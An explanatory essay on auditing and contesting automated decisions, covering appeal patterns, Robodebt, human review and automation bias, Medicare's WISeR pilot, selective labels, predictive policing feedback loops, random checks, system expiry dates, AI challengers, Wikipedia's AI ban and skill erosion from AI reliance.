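When investigators rechecked 1,000 refusals in the earlier example, 40 involved a lump sum of wages, and 24 of those were wrong. At the same rates, 4,000 of the 100,000 decisions involve lump sums, and 2,400 of these are wrong. Lump sums would therefore account for about 48 of the 100 successful appeals but only 4% of all decisions. Anyone who recorded the grounds of each successful appeal would notice how often lump sums came up.

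| What the office reviews | Files reopened | Errors corrected | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the appeals | 200 | 100 | 2% |
| The appeals and every lump-sum case | about 4,100 | 2,452 | 49% |
| Every decision | 100,000 | 5,000 | 100% |

The last two rows assume that reviewers find every error in the files they reopen. If they found only half of the remaining lump-sum errors, as they did in the individual appeals, the office would still correct about 1,276 errors, nearly thirteen times as many as through appeals alone. But unless the office also changes how the model counts lump sums, it will make the same error about 2,400 times next year.

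The office should decide in advance what triggers such a review, because it will be reluctant to start one once it knows the cost. It might reopen a whole category after ten successful appeals on the same ground, which in this example would happen after about 21 successful appeals in total. If a tribunal rules that the criterion itself is unlawful, that ruling alone should trigger a review, since the same reasoning applies to everyone the office judged by that criterion.

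### Robodebt

An independent tribunal in Australia repeatedly ruled against an automated method while the government kept using it. The scheme, launched in 2015 and later known as Robodebt, used *income averaging* to look for welfare overpayments, spreading a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job and then claimed benefits. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing, so a rightful claim looks like an overpayment.

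The minister Bill Shorten told parliament that the government had early legal advice that the Robodebt scheme did not comply with the legislation, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. People who received debt notices could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions in which it questioned the legal basis for income averaging, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*.

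Those decisions could help the individual claimants, but the tribunal heard first-tier cases in private and did not publish the results. If the government had appealed, the case would have gone to the second tier, which usually publishes its decisions. The government did not appeal, and so avoided the publicity. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the finding of the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, that the human services department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". A department can thus protect a criterion better by accepting losses in individual cases than by appealing them.

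Nobody with the power to act on the rulings had to read them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the Commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable. Even if all 431 rulings had come in a single year, they would have been only about 3% of the tribunal's roughly 13,000 annual decisions, so officials could easily miss them unless someone was assigned to look.

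Governments had also weakened the bodies that might have warned about the scheme. Crikey reports that an earlier government had abolished the Administrative Review Council, which monitored how officials applied administrative law, and that tribunal members who ruled against averaging later lost their positions. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) examines the tribunal, government lawyers, the ombudsman and the privacy regulator as checks that might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not". By the time the scheme ended, the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

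The Australian Government published responses to 56 of the Commission's recommendations and accepted them all, at least in principle. Several aim to connect tribunal rulings to the department's rules. They call for a system that brings significant tribunal cases to the department's attention, and for the tribunal to publish social security decisions. A 2024 Act replaced the tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, which has a special panel for cases that raise wider issues. The Administrative Review Council has also been restored, and its *Social Security Issues Paper* is part of an inquiry into how social security reviews work.

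Reform of automated decision-making has moved more slowly. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), the member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for a law to govern how the public service uses automated tools, with mandatory transparency, safeguards and oversight. Publishing a ruling makes it harder to ignore, but a stronger reform would require a department that loses on a point of law to either appeal by a fixed date or stop using the method.

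### What a human reviewer adds

Many institutions have an employee check the system's output to catch errors before anyone has to appeal. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that relied on such checks and concluded that people were mostly unable to do the checking the policies required, and that the promise of oversight made faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a planned form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

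Later experiments support part of this criticism. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six cases along with a language model's advice. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group's diagnostic accuracy was about 73%, compared with 85% for the other group, although all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI.

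But people do not always defer to software more than to each other. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, in which participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more wary than usual.

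Staff can also notice errors in real work. A technical fault once caused the Allegheny child-welfare tool to display wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that call screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners had information from the calls as well as the score. A reviewer who sees only a summary written by the system has much less information for spotting errors.

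An override rate cannot show whether reviewers are overriding the right outputs. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong, and reviewers override 500. Overriding exactly the wrong ones would leave no errors, but overriding at random would correct about 25 errors and introduce about 475 new ones, leaving about 950. An office therefore has to measure overrides separately for outputs it knows are right and outputs it knows are wrong.

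Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, is more optimistic about automation. An official who fines a food company for storing food too warm does not have to explain how a thermometer works, only show that it measures accurately. Coglianese argues that US agencies could justify AI decisions in much the same way, by testing the system against the existing process. But an overall test can miss groups for whom the model is usually wrong, such as the people with lump sums, and appeals are one way to find these groups.

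Coglianese also thinks people need contact with a human who listens to them and acknowledges their situation, even if the system is accurate. That is a good reason to offer a conversation, but a conversation does not replace a review, because a sympathetic official who cannot change the decision leaves the claimant no better off financially.

### Rights to human review

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. In the first two cases, a person can give her view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. In the third, the law must contain suitable safeguards.

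After the *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores, an institution may not be able to avoid these duties just by having an employee sign whatever the system recommends. The ruling does not settle how much independent work the employee must do.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. This could help a reviewer, but it does not entitle a claimant to a review of her case. The European Commission has proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14.

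The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives organisations much more freedom to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, though tighter limits still apply if they use sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Much of the protection now comes after the decision instead of before it, so whether people in Britain are worse off depends largely on how well the appeals work.

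### WISeR, a test under way in US Medicare

Since 1 January 2026, private companies using AI have reviewed requests for certain treatments under Original Medicare, the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. The programme, Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), covers treatments such as steroid injections for back pain in six states, may affect about 6.4 million people and is due to run until the end of 2031 (Terzo, 2026, *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*).

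A doctor can ask the state's contractor for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the contractor review the claim before payment. Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington state, explains in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that AI may approve a request but not refuse one. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. In Texas, about 62% of requests are approved on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If the two figures describe the same requests, physicians approved more than half of those not approved at first, so they did not simply refuse whatever the software had not approved.

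Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* still doubt that busy clinicians will resist automation bias. The contractors also have a financial interest in the result. The US Government Accountability Office's legal decision *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that they earn a share of the spending they prevent, whereas the companies that ordinarily review Medicare claims are paid the cost of the review. The share can reach 20%, according to Terzo.

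CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, counters this incentive in several ways. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a contractor earns nothing for a refusal that is later overturned, and must return any payment it has already received for it. It can earn only one payment per patient for each treatment, and it bears the cost when a doctor resubmits a request, which doctors may do as often as they like. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or end a contract.

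These safeguards are weaker when few people challenge refusals. Suppose a contractor earns $100 per refusal. If doctors and patients get only 2% of wrong refusals overturned, as in the worked example, the contractor keeps an average of $98 per wrong refusal. A poor quality score reduces payments by only 5 to 10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS. The contractor would still keep at least $88, unless an audit led to a harsher penalty.

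A formal appeal is also hard to obtain. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that doctors can appeal only after they have provided the treatment and Medicare has denied the claim. Before then, they can resubmit the request or discuss it with a clinician, but the same contractor handles both. A clinic that will not risk treating a patient without payment therefore has no claim to appeal.

Some contractors failed at the first step, which is notifying people of decisions. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six contractors between January and March. CMS told New Jersey's contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three days. Arizona's contractor had sent no decision letters, and Washington's had sent some that were blank or incomplete.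 New Jersey's contractor said it had resolved most causes of its backlog, and Arizona's said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review.

Virtix Health reports that its average turnaround fell from almost nine days at the start to about half a day by the eleventh week, but Hanson cites an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone was taking four to eight weeks. Both could be true if the contractor measures each submission separately while the hospitals count from the first request to the final approval. An auditor should ask for the hospitals' measure, because it shows how long the patient waits.

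The number of refusals is also uncertain. Terzo reports that two contractors refused 5,944 requests in the first three months, while EFF puts the figure for two contractors at more than 20,000. Both accounts draw on the records from EFF's lawsuit. EFF also reports that Virtix refused more requests than it approved during that period.

Even an agreed count would not show how many refusals were wrong. A study of the programme's first six months found that, relative to other states, steroid injections of the kind it covers fell by 15.0% and the other treatments it covers fell by 19.5%. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that the researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Appeals alone cannot settle this, because some patients may not have asked for treatment after hearing about the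 new procedure.

In a June 2026 letter, Representative DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS for useful information, including how often people appeal, how often a discussion between doctors overturns a refusal, and what qualifications the reviewers have. CMS could add an independent recheck of a random sample of refusals, with payment that doesn't depend on the result.

### The cost of appeals and who uses them

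Easy appeals take up a lot of reviewers' time. DLA Piper notes that when CMS paid auditors a share of what they recovered, the resulting denials produced a large backlog of appeals. People who were correctly refused also appeal, and the time reviewers spend on their cases delays everyone else's.

However, reviewing a pattern can cost much less per error than hearing appeals one at a time. Suppose an appeal costs the office in the worked example €400, while checking a file for a single known mistake costs €100. The 200 appeals then cost €80,000, or €800 per correction. Checking the remaining lump-sum files costs about €390,000 but corrects another 2,352 errors, or about €166 per correction.

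The more troubling objection is that appeals mostly help people who know how to use them. Suppose half of the 5,000 people wrongly refused have an adviser, and 7% of that half appeal but only 1% of the other half do. The average is still 4%, but people with advisers receive seven times as many corrections. Reviewing all similar cases after a successful appeal spreads the benefit, because it also reopens the files of people who didn't appeal. This doesn't help if an error affects only people who never appeal, so the office also needs to recheck a random sample of cases.

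AI may make appeals easier to write. The Los Angeles Times article *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) describes a teacher with bile duct cancer whose insurer repeatedly refused to pay for a liver transplant. She won approval with help from Claimable, a company that uses AI to draft appeal letters, and received the transplant in May. If many more people appeal this way, offices that hear each case separately will face longer queues, which will give them another reason to look for patterns across cases.

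### Figures that reveal an empty appeal route

Few denials may be reversed even when most appeals succeed. According to figures that Terzo cites, four in five appeals in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Original Medicare, succeeded in 2024, but nine in ten denials were never appealed. Only about 8% of denials were therefore reversed. A high success rate also does not prove that the first decisions were careless. ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says* reports that outside reviewers in New York overturned between 43% and 85% of denials, depending on the insurer, but cautions that some patients may have supplied new information.

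An auditor should therefore read several figures together and ask what else might explain each of them:

| Figure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refused people who appeal | Very low, although a random sample finds many errors | Staff correct mistakes informally before anyone appeals |
| Share of appeals that succeed | Near zero, although the sample finds many errors | The people who appeal are mostly those whom the office refused correctly |
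| Time from appeal to final decision | Longer than claimants can manage without the money | The office pays them while they wait |
| Cases the office concedes before a ruling | Many concessions on the same legal point | The office has already changed the rule and is clearing old cases |
| Grounds on which appeals succeed | The same ground succeeds year after year | The cases all date from before a correction |

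The auditor can test most of these explanations by asking the office to list each criterion it has changed because of an appeal, with the dates of the first successful appeal on that ground and of the change. If the office has lost dozens of appeals on one ground and cannot name a change or a court that upheld its rule, its appeals are correcting individual cases but not the system.

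## Keeping new evidence coming in

An office learns from appeals only about people it has refused or penalised. If a fraud model clears someone who is cheating, nobody appeals, and the office may never discover the mistake.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. The model flags 500 claims, and investigators check only those, confirming fraud in 300. The model has missed the other 700, but the office knows only about fraud the model flagged, so the model seems to miss nothing. If investigators also checked 500 unflagged claims at random, they would find about 37 more cases of fraud.

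### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers call this kind of gap a *selective labels* problem. In the standard case, an institution observes outcomes only for the people a system let through. A bank, for example, learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected ones would have. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial audits.

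The gap distorts tests of a system as well as its training. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers who tested credit models only on approved applicants got a misleading picture of how accurate and fair the models were for all applicants.

Retraining can make a model's errors worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example with two kinds of loan applicant, all of whom would repay. The lender's first model slightly favours the kind that makes up 10% of applicants, and the lender approves only them. They all repay, so retraining on their records strengthens the preference as far as the model's settings allow. The best model of this type would have no preference, but the lender's data can't show this because the other 90% never get loans.

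Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to the cases that resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that such methods often fail when past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, even if the data include everything the decision-makers knew. If a bank has rejected every applicant of a certain kind, it has no repayment records from such applicants to give more weight to.

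Valdrighi and colleagues instead assume a range for how likely each rejected applicant was to repay, and retrain the model for the worst case in that range. In a simulated lending market, this did almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. But the possible error grows with the share of applicants rejected and the width of the range. A bank that knows nothing about the rejected applicants has to use a range from 0 to 100%, and to narrow it, the bank needs evidence that doesn't come from the system's decisions.

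### Patrols that find crime where they go

Some predictions also change the outcome they predict. A warning that a patient is at high risk may lead to treatment that prevents the disease, which makes the warning look wrong. In predictive policing, where software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, acting on a prediction can instead make it look right.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer and two areas. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball of that colour. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and luck. When a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and 11% in the other,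 the second area eventually gets nearly every patrol.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because people can report a crime wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives these long-run shares of patrols for the area with less crime:

| Crime rates in the two areas | Share in proportion to crime | Patrol discoveries only | Reports and discoveries weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
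| 10% and 11% | 48% | 0% | 46% |
| 10% and 20% | 33% | 0% | 27% |

The zeros apply only if the process runs forever. If both areas start with 100 records and add more at the average rates, the 11% area needs about 3 trillion records before it gets 90% of the patrols. The loop can be much faster if the areas differ more and old records drop out. In simulations of this kind based on drug crime in Oakland, California, patrols converged on a single area within 1,000 days, although that area should have received only 57% of them.

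Sending the officer to a random area each day would reveal the true rates. Ensign and colleagues also propose a fix that keeps the software. If police spend 90% of their time in one area, they leave out of the software's data 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In simulations, this kept the predictions close to the correct split. The fix works only if officers who visit an area find crime at its true rate and residents report crime equally often everywhere.

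The second condition often fails. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation of Bogotá in which the model predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes. The paper's own simulation of Baltimore compared predictive policing with the older practice of sending patrols to past hot spots. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was on average both fairer and more accurate, but its bias grew faster. In some versions it sent too many patrols to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier studies had suggested. The direction of the bias therefore depends on local records, so a city cannot assume that another city's results apply to it.

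Field evidence is thinner. A randomised trial in Los Angeles, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of arrests. But Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial compared the software with human analysts who also chose hot spots, and did not examine the effects of long use. Los Angeles dropped the software, PredPol, in 2020. According to the R Street Institute, a US think tank, an analysis of about 23,600 predictions that PredPol's renamed successor generated for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched reported crimes. The institute also cites a review of 161 studies of such systems, only six of which met the strongest standard of evidence.

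### Deciding a random share of cases without the system

A welfare office can get independent evidence by taking some cases away from the system:

1. Draw 2% of new cases at random before anyone sees a score. From 50,000 cases a year, that gives 1,000.
2. Let the system score them, but hide the scores.
3. Have caseworkers decide from payslips, interviews and other original evidence, with a second person checking their findings.
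4. Count how often the hidden score would have led to the wrong decision.

If that happens in 80 of the 1,000 cases, the observed error rate is 8%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 6.3% and 9.7%. Precision depends mainly on the number of cases drawn, not on their share of the total. An office with only 5,000 cases a year would need to draw nearly as many to be equally sure.

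Rare groups need a larger sample. The 60% error rate for lump sums in the earlier example came from only 40 cases, so its margin of error is 15 points. Cutting that to 5 points takes about 370 lump-sum cases. The office can oversample these cases and adjust for this when it calculates the overall error rate.

Randomising is easiest to defend when the draw can only help the person, or when nobody knows which of two decisions is better. A random fraud check takes up an honest claimant's time and worries her, so the office should keep paying her during the check and announce in advance that such checks happen. A bank that approves rejected applicants at random helps some of them but leaves others with debts they cannot pay. It can limit the harm by choosing people just below the cut-off and offering small loans. A court should never detain people at random, and releasing them at random could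 endanger others.

Some philosophers also value randomness for the sake of the people being selected. Kathleen Creel favours it in hiring, because applicants whom every system excludes could reasonably object if an easy alternative would give them a chance. Hedden and Raghavan mention the reply that only final outcomes matter, but they call it controversial and do not rely on it. The case for random checks doesn't depend on this dispute, because the checks also reveal errors that affect everyone else.

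Where deciding by lot would be unfair, institutions can partly rely on differences between decision-makers instead. If a court assigns cases to judges in rotation, a lenient judge will release some defendants whom a strict one would have detained, and the court can see what those defendants do. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out how much can be learned from such differences. The court still learns nothing about defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains. Judges may also know things that are not in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that comparing an algorithm with human judges may then give only a range of answers unless researchers make strong assumptions.

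Random checks can lose their value without anyone cancelling them. A busy manager may exempt urgent cases, then difficult ones, until the sample contains mostly easy cases. Caseworkers may also start looking up the hidden scores to save time. Comparing the cases drawn with the cases completed will reveal the exemptions, and the access log will show whether caseworkers have looked up the scores.

### Exploring where the evidence is thin

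A random draw consists mostly of common cases, which the office already knows a lot about. *Exploration* means deliberately choosing some cases because their outcomes would be informative.

One method adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate. Suppose 30% of 1,000 past applicants with an ordinary career path did well in a job, compared with 25% of 20 applicants with an unusual one. A firm that always picked the higher estimate would keep choosing the ordinary path and learn nothing more about the unusual one. The standard errors are about 1.4 and 9.7 points. If the firm adds one standard error to each estimate, the ordinary path scores 31.4 and the unusual path 34.7, so the firm interviews more people with unusual paths. If their success rate is still 25% after 200 of them, their score falls to about 28.1 and the firm stops.

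Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested this approach in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), using past applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They compared the company's interview choices with those of two algorithms. A conventional algorithm picked the applicants most likely to be hired, while an exploring algorithm also gave a bonus to applicants whose prospects were more uncertain. Both chose applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the company's screeners chose. Compared with the screeners, the conventional algorithm chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, but the exploring one increased diversity. The exploring algorithm also learned more effectively when the researchers simulated changes in applicant quality.

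The company did not use either algorithm to choose applicants, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened to people it never interviewed, partly by comparing strict and lenient screeners. Their main measure of quality, whether someone would be hired, also depends on the interviewers' own judgment. If interviewers reject unusual candidates out of habit, the algorithm will come to rate them as poor prospects. A firm that explores should therefore track how the people it hires perform on the job.

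Exploration is also easy to cut because its costs appear this quarter and its benefits come later. A manager may keep the programme but shrink the bonus until it no longer changes who gets interviewed. The firm can check by listing the people it interviewed only because of the bonus. If the list is empty, or if those people's results are never used in the next version of the model, exploration has stopped.

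### Systems that lapse unless they pass a test

Random checks and exploration produce evidence, but an institution can ignore it. With an *expiry date*, the system shuts off on a fixed day unless someone revalidates it on recent cases. This shifts the burden of proof, which usually falls on the system's critics, to its defenders.

The rule should also make weak evidence count against renewal, so that nobody can keep a system by testing it too little. Suppose an office tolerates an error rate of at most 10% and requires the whole margin of error to lie below that. If the system gets 8% of 1,000 random cases wrong, the margin extends up to 9.7% and the office can renew it. If it gets 8% of only 100 random cases wrong, the margin extends up to 13.3% and the system lapses.

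The test cases have to come from the random draw, because using cases the system had chosen would repeat the original problem. A retrained model needs the same test, since recent training data may contain the old errors. The expiry date should depend on how fast conditions change. If a system's error rate starts at 5% and rises by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 8% in six months, so an annual test comes too late.

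Renewal easily becomes a formality, especially if the office has no other way to handle its cases. The US Congress set 16 sections of the Patriot Act, a 2001 security law, to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Repeated "temporary" extensions are a sign that the expiry date no longer matters. An office can make renewal harder to approve without scrutiny by publishing the pass mark before the test and having someone other than the vendor run it.

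### Challengers with access and a duty to publish

Tests measure errors that someone has thought to look for. A *challenger* is a person, team or AI system whose job is to argue that a judgment or criterion is wrong. Challengers need access to files, software settings and a copy of the system for running invented cases. They should have to publish their findings by a fixed date, without needing the office's approval, and the office should have to reply.

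Some of the best field evidence comes from the social network X, where an AI drafts fact-checking notes and volunteers rate them and suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed 19,146 versions of these notes and could measure the effect of accepted suggestions on 285 revisions. Notes improved most after suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim, especially suggestions from active contributors. The study wasn't an experiment, so the drafts that drew these challenges may have had more room for improvement in ways the researchers couldn't measure. These notes also reached the public less often than others, largely because too few people rated them. An office that appoints someone to challenge AI judgments but gives them only an hour a week should likewise expect fewer improvements to take effect.

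AI critics can find errors that human reviewers miss, as the AI reviewers of *Nature* papers did. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also flagged bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

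In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. But the debaters could quote from the story, which contained the answer, whereas a benefit file may lack the document that would settle the case.

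A challenger who works with the same managers for years may stop raising objections they dislike. An AI challenger may repeat the same kinds of criticism until staff dismiss them without reading them. The office can rotate the role and occasionally plant new kinds of errors to see whether the challenger finds them. If a challenger publishes every quarter but has never led the office to change a criterion or defend one in detail, the challenges are probably a formality.

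### Wikipedia's ban on AI-written articles

Public knowledge also needs sources that do not simply repeat AI answers. On 20 March 2026, volunteer editors of the English-language Wikipedia voted to ban AI-written text from articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports of AI-related problems were overwhelming editors. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that an earlier rule had banned only using AI to write new articles from scratch.

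Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite content. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as they review the changes and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions if they know the language well enough to check the result. Writing like a chatbot is not enough reason to restrict an editor.

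That last provision matters because people make mistakes when they judge from style whether an AI wrote something. Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide says that heavy users of language models recognise AI-written articles about 90% of the time. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new articles are AI-written, and a reviewer correctly identifies 90% of each kind. She flags 180 AI-written articles and 80 human-written ones, so almost a third of the articles she flags were written by people.

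IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) reports that volunteers flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts as AI-written in late 2025 and 15 to 16% in early 2026. Wikipedia's ban came too late to explain much of the decline, and writers may have become better at hiding their use of AI. The report also describes citations that do not support the text as a common problem. Checking citations is slower than looking for telltale phrases, but it finds false claims regardless of who wrote them. If volunteers delete articles for their style and stop checking sources, they will enforce the ban without protecting Wikipedia's accuracy.

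### What a label of origin can show

Elsewhere on the web, a ban is impractical. Druck and Smith cite an estimate that websites now publish as many AI-written articles as human-written ones. Labels can at least help readers, search tools and the developers of later models identify AI-written text. A label can be a visible notice or a *watermark*, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that software can detect. Google tested a watermark on about 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot, and users rated marked and unmarked answers equally good.

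Such labels describe who or what wrote the text, not where the claim came from. If a person wrote up a chatbot's answer in their own words, the text would have no watermark and the label "human-written" would be true, but readers would still have no independent evidence for the claim.

Labels can also mislead. Readers who see "AI-generated" on most pages will soon ignore it, and may start to treat unlabelled pages as reliable. It would be more useful to label each important claim with the evidence behind it, such as "employer's payroll record, checked on 3 June" or "chatbot answer, unchecked". These labels also depend on the writer's honesty, but a reader can ask to see a payroll record. They become useless once writers fill them in automatically, so editors should trace a few back to the source every month.

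### AI-written Community Notes on X

X lets AI write corrections, but people decide whether to publish them. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers propose short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's proposals. A note becomes public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI accounts have also been able to propose notes.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that became public in June 2026. Of the posts with a public note, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by an AI. The daily number of public notes has grown by 86% since AI writers joined.

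Independent evidence suggests that the notes are good by the raters' standards. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, but the advantage was smaller among raters closer to the political extremes. 13% of the AI notes became public, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI notes usually came later and so collected fewer ratings.

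*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* found that an accurate, neutral note may still fail to win enough support from raters. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, checked 189 posts containing false claims about the 2026 US midterm elections and found public notes on only 13, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). The claims were highly partisan, and opponents rarely agree on such claims.

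Selective labels affect this system too. X's AI writer uses a filter to predict which posts will earn a public note, and its developers train the filter on posts that earned one before. In the largest feed, the filter lets through only 17% of posts. That feed contained 73% of the posts for which people had written a successful note before filtering, and 56% after. Miller and colleagues could measure this loss only because people write notes independently of the filter. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) gives human writers the role of covering topics that AI writers overlook.

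That independent evidence may be shrinking. Indicator, a publication about online deception, counted between 30,000 and 40,000 people writing notes each month in 2024 and found that the number mostly declined in 2025. If people stop writing notes because AI notes appear first, the filter's mistakes will become harder to detect, and its measured performance may even improve.

X already submits a second model's note on a random 10% of posts, which helps it compare models but does not test the filter. To test the filter, X could also send the writer a random 1% of the posts the filter rejects, about 200 a day at June's volume. Raters would spend time on some notes that never become public, so a team under pressure to save ratings would be tempted to filter the random posts too.

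## Keeping the ability to work without the system

Random checks and challengers may show that an office should stop using a system, but the office can do so only if someone can still do the work without it. An AI system can become hard to leave because it gains value with use, as in Arthur's model, and also because the people who would have to replace it lose their skill.

### Why returning can be harder than adopting

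Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models workers who all do the same task, some with AI and some without. Work without AI is worth the worker's skill s, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (expert). Work with AI is worth b, whoever does it. Skill grows with practice and decays with reliance on AI:

ds/dt = λ_H·(1 − s) without AI

ds/dt = −λ_A·s with AI

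Here λ_H is the speed of learning and λ_A the speed of forgetting. From time to time, each worker looks at a random colleague and may copy that colleague's way of working. The better the colleague's results are compared with her own, the more likely she is to copy. She doesn't consider that the colleague may be more skilled than she is.

If everyone is an expert, AI spreads only when b is above 1. If everyone has instead relied on AI until their skill is gone, a worker who goes back to working alone produces almost nothing at first, and she may give up before her results are good enough for anyone to copy. The population returns to working alone only if her skill, averaged over the time she holds out, exceeds b, which at the model's default setting requires b to be below about 0.32. When b is between 0.32 and 1, experts keep working without AI and dependent workers keep using it.

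For illustration, Lambiotte supposes that workers reconsider about once a week and that skills take about five weeks to adapt. At the 0.32 threshold, someone who returns to working without AI does so for two weeks on average, which is too short to regain most of her skill. Doubling the speed of learning raises the threshold to 0.49, so retraining makes it easier to return. The speed of forgetting changes neither threshold, but when people forget faster, fewer AI users are needed to make the population dependent.

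A temporary discount can therefore have a lasting effect. In simulations where workers made 2% of their choices at random, Lambiotte temporarily raised b from 0.6 to 1.2. Every simulated population went back to working mostly without AI when the increase lasted 15 weeks, but none did when it lasted 17. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for more AI help when it was cheaper, and that those who asked did worse once it was gone. People who found the puzzles hard may also have asked more often, so the help may not have caused all of the difference.

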